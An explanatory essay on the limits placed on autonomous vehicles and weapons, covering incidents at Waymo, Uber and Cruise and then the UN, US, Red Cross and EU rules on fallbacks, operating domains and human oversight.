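Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 include several cases of cars that moved when they should have stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explains there that it designed its software to avoid impeding buses, so a rule against blocking traffic may have conflicted with the rule to wait. On faster roads, cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable but only slow down when they should have stopped, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

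Waymo found it harder to fix how its cars handled freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) gives two possible reasons why cars drove into these zones at speed. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, without a collision. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

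A confirmation request would have been of little use at freeway speed, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres a second, so it travels 156 metres before a five-second reply arrives. Because the cars could not get a quick human answer or reliably recognise closed lanes, Waymo was left with the bluntest limit, a smaller operating domain.

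### Tempe, 2018

The power cut harmed people mostly by causing delays. People were directly injured in two older cases, both of which involved a limit that engineers had added for a sensible reason.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the software through the last seconds, using the accounts in Smart Cities Dive and in *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI:

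| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected her but did not label her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It kept changing her label, among them "vehicle" and "other", and reset its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and it planned to steer around an object that it treated as stationary |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, with the car travelling at 40 mph |
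| 0.2 | It alerted the safety driver that the car had begun a gradual slowdown |

The resets contributed more to the collision than the wrong labels did. Tracking software calculates an object's movement from its past positions. If a woman moves 0.75 metres to the left every half second, three positions are enough to forecast that in five seconds she will be 7.5 metres further over, in the car's lane. When the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with only one position, which isn't enough to calculate direction or speed. A system that labelled her a "vehicle" throughout but kept her past positions might well have predicted the collision.

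Waymo had a problem in 2026 that appears related. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo's public explanation doesn't describe the software in detail, but a car that retained the officer's last signal would presumably have stayed where it was.

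Uber's car also had no working automatic emergency braking, because Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency steering and braking, which were known to behave erratically, and Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever the computer drove. Instead, the system used a one-second pause, called action suppression, to check a hazard and give the driver time to take over. The F-16's designers also worried about needless interventions, but they delayed a strong automatic recovery until the last safe moment, whereas Uber's pause began after that moment had passed.

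A rough calculation shows what the second was worth. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car was about 21.5 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. If it had braked at once at 6 m/s², it would have hit her at

$$\sqrt{17.9^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 21.5} \approx 7.9 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph. One second later it was 3.6 metres away, and the same braking would have brought it down only to about 37 mph. Immediate braking would not have prevented the collision, but pedestrians are far more likely to survive at 18 mph than at 37.

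Better perception could have prevented the crash. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The car would have been over 70 metres away at that point, and braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in 27 metres. But the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case, because engineers who already know how a crash happened can easily build software that passes that one test.

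With the automatic brakes off, the car relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to look up and brake. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. An attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian in time, but Uber had chosen to make one person's attention the only remaining protection.

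### A programmed pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed fallback was to pull over out of traffic. The car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

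Cruise recalled its 950 cars that November and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision. California's regulators had already taken away the company's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California Assembly. Cruise eventually closed its robotaxi service.

Pulling over is good behaviour after most minor collisions because it clears the lane, as San Francisco's firefighters later asked Waymo to do. But it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, and Cruise's software did not establish that before the car moved. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would get out and look, or at least not drive on. Engineers can program a cruder version of this caution. If the software was tracking a person just before an impact and loses her just afterwards, the car stays still until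 someone has checked.

That rule brings back the confirmation request in a setting where it makes more sense. Waymo's cars caused harm by waiting for a person at junctions they could usually have crossed safely. Cruise's car did not wait, even though blocking a lane for a few minutes would have done little harm. Whether a car should ask first depends on how much harm a wrong move would do compared with an unnecessary wait, so a single rule about when to ask can't suit both cases.

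### Comparing the causes

These cases usually combine faulty perception, a fallback that was unsafe in its setting, and a human who was absent or mistaken. The table indicates whether correcting one of these would have been enough to prevent or reduce the harm.

| Case | Better perception | A different fallback | A better human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | Only a little, since the cars can recognise dark signals | Yes, if the cars had waited outside the traffic lane | Yes, quick replies would have freed the cars |
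| Austin school bus | Yes, if the car had recognised the signals itself | Yes, if it had waited for the stop arms to fold | Yes, the reply came but was wrong |
| Tempe | Yes, with over five seconds to act | Partly, since immediate hard braking would have softened the impact | Probably, if the driver had watched the road |
| Cruise | Yes, if the software had registered the person underneath | Yes, if the car had stayed where it was | Only if the car had waited for an answer |

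A different fallback would have helped in every incident in the table, and the fallback is often easier to change than perception or remote assistance. Engineers can't guarantee that a camera will recognise every object or that a remote worker will always be quick and correct, but they can decide in advance what the car does when both fail. The right fallback still depends on the situation, because staying still was right when a person was under the Cruise car and wrong when a car was in front of an ambulance.

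Most rows also contain more than one "yes", so naming a single cause is partly a choice about who should fix the problem. The NTSB named the driver's conduct as the probable cause in Tempe, but the same facts would support naming the tracking software or the disabled automatic braking.

### Why one case gives no failure rate

An incident can disprove a claim that something can't happen. The Cruise crash showed that pulling over is not always a safe fallback, and the power cut showed that remote help does not always keep up with demand. When the logs are good, investigators can also establish the order of events and sometimes, as with the braking calculation above, how much a particular delay mattered.

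An incident report can't show how often the same kind of incident will happen. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles and drags one pedestrian. The 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one case per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million, a 220-fold range. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because people usually start counting miles only after an incident, and fleets without one aren't investigated.

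Repeated incidents are stronger evidence than a single incident that a fault persists. According to The Straits Times, most of the school-bus violations now under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. That is good reason to doubt the fix, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars passed or waited for correctly.

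Miles are also the wrong unit for judging a fallback, which would be better measured by harm per activation. For Cruise, that would mean counting how often its cars pulled over after a collision and how often this made things worse. Waymo's 7,000 crossings seem to be the right denominator for the power cut, but the successes may well include a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before driving across.

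## Laws and standards: the limits that institutions require

Companies adopted most of the limits described so far voluntarily. Governments and international bodies impose others, or are trying to. Most of the rules below are too new, too general or too far from adoption for anyone to know whether they make people safer.

### Lane keeping and the ten-second request

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves without the driver watching the road. At first it allowed automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Since January 2023 the speed limit has been 130 km/h, and the car may also change lanes by itself.

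The regulation links a system's maximum speed to its detection range. A system limited to 60 km/h must detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² from that speed takes 34.7 metres, so the car has 11.3 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, to detect a stationary obstacle and start braking.

When the car is about to leave its operating domain, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts its fallback after at least ten seconds (sooner if it has a severe fault), switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

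At 60 km/h, a car that requests that the driver take over, holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 200 metres before it stops. At 130 km/h it travels about 520 metres. The request is therefore useful for a motorway exit on the car's map, but the car has to handle a mattress in the lane without the driver.

### The 2026 rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) reports that the rules also cover cars in which nobody is ready to take over. The forum adopted two parallel texts because authorities in Europe and Japan approve a model before sale, whereas manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars.

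UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited process for managing safety, credible simulators, and a way to monitor and report how their cars perform after sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. That seems early for the approval regulation, since the lane-keeping regulation took seven months to do so. Early 2027 is more likely.

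The new rules are less like a driving test than the lane-keeping regulation is. They rely more on a safety case than on pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in its operating domain. The approach suits systems as different as a motorway lorry and a city shuttle, and a company can't pass just by training its software on a published list of tests. But an assessor has to notice what the argument leaves out. A safety case for Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre could have convinced an assessor who didn't consider that a person might be under the car.

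Amendments proposed in May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), still include some fixed numbers. They set a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallbacks and require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would have covered the Tempe crash from first detection to impact, but it would not cover a ten-minute wait at a junction.

The negotiators also argued about whether to add animals to the definition of road users, as an organisation called Sentient Futures had proposed. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects under the new definition. The negotiators postponed the question to a July meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

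### American plans and the Zoox exemption

US federal standards specify a car's equipment and crash protection but include no test of how well software drives. Jonathan Morrison, head of the road-safety agency NHTSA, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, so that manufacturers can know for certain whether a vehicle complies. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), which includes the interview, links the plan to incidents involving construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes.

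Morrison wants something closer to a driving test than the UN approach is. Companies would find it easier to plan for, but the tests could miss whatever their designers didn't foresee. The timetable is also tight. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced a $5 million consortium with an arm of the engineering body SAE to gather data for the standard over three years. Officials want to finish the rule before the presidential term ends in January 2029, about six months before the data gathering is due to end.

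On the same day, the agency gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the first exemption for commercial robotaxis. The law firm Hunton (2026) lists the eight standards from which Zoox needs an exemption, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of the cars a year for two years.

An unusual condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as Zoox's technology matures. Until now, robotaxi companies have mostly decided for themselves when to widen their operating domains, subject to state permits. For Zoox, a federal agency can withhold part of the domain until it has seen how the cars perform. This is sensible if the agency publishes the evidence it uses to widen the limits. Zoox still needs permission from each state, and California requires several permits.

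The cap on the number of cars limits the harm that a faulty design can do nationally, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from concentrating its cars in one place. The San Francisco power cut involved 829 Waymo cars, far fewer than the 5,000 that Zoox could deploy in two years.

A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California addresses that local problem more directly. According to Mondaq, it would let officials issue an emergency geofence lasting up to 72 hours and give cars two minutes to comply. Companies would also have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. A car boxed in by a crowd, as many were on 4 July, could be unable to comply even if it received the order immediately.

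### The Red Cross proposal for weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits on autonomous weapons in 2021. The proposal would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and it would keep the weapons away from civilians. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene or deactivate it in time.

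ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the restriction on targets, which would permit attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank remains a military objective over time, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target only until the soldiers get off and it returns to civilian use. A weapon with the bus on its target list may not detect that change.

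The reason for the ban on targeting people is similar. Even if software could tell soldiers from civilians perfectly, it would still have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The committee finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could do this without a serious risk of breaking the law.

Limits on area and duration keep the commander's information from going out of date. Suppose a commander sees no civilians in an area, and civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre about once every two hours. The expected number of arrivals is the rate multiplied by the area and the time:

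$$0.5 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.08 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.5 \times 50 \times 6 = 150$$

The first result is for a weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, and the second is for one that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why the committee wants to limit both area and duration. Neither limit corrects a recognition error. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, a target list that contains only tanks does not protect the tractor either.

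### The Pentagon's directive

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

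Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive and the Red Cross proposal both restrict the area and time in which a weapon may operate, but the directive lets the commander decide how large those limits are. It also has no general ban on targeting people and no rule that limits targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. Because the directive is department policy, the department can change it without approval from Congress or another country.

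### What the UN talks kept and dropped

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In December 2025 their expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was close to the Red Cross position. It would limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, including through learning in the field.

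Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that shuts itself down after 30 minutes could meet this rule even if nobody could stop it before then.

By July 2026, the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature and did not ban targeting people, according to the ICRC. It still required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms the need for human control and judgement but drops all four words, along with references to design and development. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the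 text.

France listed other gaps at a meeting the following week, including limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission and legal reviews of modified systems, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, emphasised what remained, including a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

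The report also defines the kind of system it covers as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without the operator's intervention. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains how this definition applies when people choose targets in advance. If an officer picks out a particular formation of tanks, people have determined the target. But the definition covers a system that decides which objects in an area to attack after the officer enters "tanks", so a list of permitted classes, however short, doesn't count as a human choice of target.

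The definition may still be hard to apply to a network. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes a network in which any of several sensors may find a target, another component may confirm it and a third may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which machines will form the weapon. That would make it difficult to test the system or decide where to put the off switch.

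*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV, 2026) reports that the convention's review conference in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference did not open negotiations on binding rules. By September, 76 states had supported negotiating a binding treaty, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block negotiations.

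### The case against binding limits

States that resist a treaty argue that existing law is sufficient. Humanitarian law requires any attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. Russia told the September meeting that it sees no convincing reason for additional preventive bans. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines.

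Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that human control need not be constant and direct in every phase, and that a weapon may navigate and protect itself within a mission that a person has authorised. It also wanted assurance that no state would have to share source code or training data. India worries that rules could impede legitimate research and stresses that states face different security threats.

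Some of this is persuasive, because a rule that required approval for every shot would disable defences against missiles that arrive faster than a person can respond. However, the Red Cross proposal already allows those defences, since it permits targets that are military objectives by nature, and a missile is one. Russia's claim about reduced harm could be true, but Russia gave the meeting no evidence for it.

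The duties in existing law fall on people, who need enough information to carry them out, and this weakens the argument for relying on that law alone. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander can't weigh the harm of an attack without that knowledge. Limits on where and when the weapon can operate provide some of it, which is a good reason to make those limits binding rather than let each state decide how much its commanders need to know.

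Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s. It would not bind Russia or the United States, both leading developers of these weapons, unless they joined.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

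- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A failure in software that adjusts a city's traffic lights could endanger people. The software's supervisor would need to know, for example, that it misjudges queues in snow, recognise when this is happening, and be able to switch the lights back to fixed timings. Cutting power to the lights would also stop the software, but it would leave the junctions dark, which is not the safe state the Act refers to.

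The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's oversight duty will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft, including many drones, to their own safety laws, although the EU must take the duty into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act entirely excludes systems used only for military purposes.

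### Control without understanding, and the reverse

| Text | Recognition | Place | Action | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN lane-keeping regulation | Minimum detection distance | Roads with separated traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists | Up to 130 km/h; a stop if the driver doesn't respond | Driver takes over on request or at will |
| UN driverless rules, 2026 | Response to road users; status of animals under discussion | Domain for which the maker shows safety | At least as good as a competent driver | No driver needed |
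| Zoox exemption | No federal test yet | Federal authorisations and state permits | No federal driving test yet; 2,500 cars a year | Agency can widen the authorisations |
| Red Cross proposal | Military objectives by nature; never people | Limited area and time, away from civilians | Limited scale; predictable effects | Supervision, intervention and deactivation |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No general ban on targeting people | Area and time that fit the commander's intentions | Break off or ask if outside them | "Appropriate" judgement; senior review |
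| UN weapons draft, December 2025 (later weakened) | Limited target types; military objects only | Defined perimeter and limited time | Limited number of attacks | Chain of command; deactivation or self-destruction |
| EU AI Act | No specific limit | No specific limit | Halt in a safe state | Override and stop |

The lane-keeping regulation requires the car to make its request for the driver to take over unmistakable, but doesn't require it to give the reason. A driver who looks up from a film may not know whether a sensor has failed or the motorway is about to end.

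The rules for driverless cars require recordings that help investigators understand a crash, but the people inside may have no way to prevent one. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that nobody is meant to drive. That may be the right choice for safety, since a passenger who stamps on the pedal in fast traffic can cause a crash, but it leaves control entirely with the software and the company. The camera images in these recordings show what was in front of the car, but not why the planner chose its path.

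In the weapons talks, states kept provisions on human control but dropped those on explainability. Human control is possible to some extent without explainability. A commander can limit the damage a drone does by confining it to one square kilometre for ten minutes, without knowing how it recognises a tank. But if the drone hits a tractor and nobody can find out why, the commander has no good basis for deciding whether to send the next one.

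American policy asks more of the US military than the September report asks of all states. Directive 3000.09 calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Human Rights Watch does not say which state wanted the word "explainability" removed from the UN text. If it was the United States, it presumably objected to an international obligation, since its own armed forces already work under a similar requirement.
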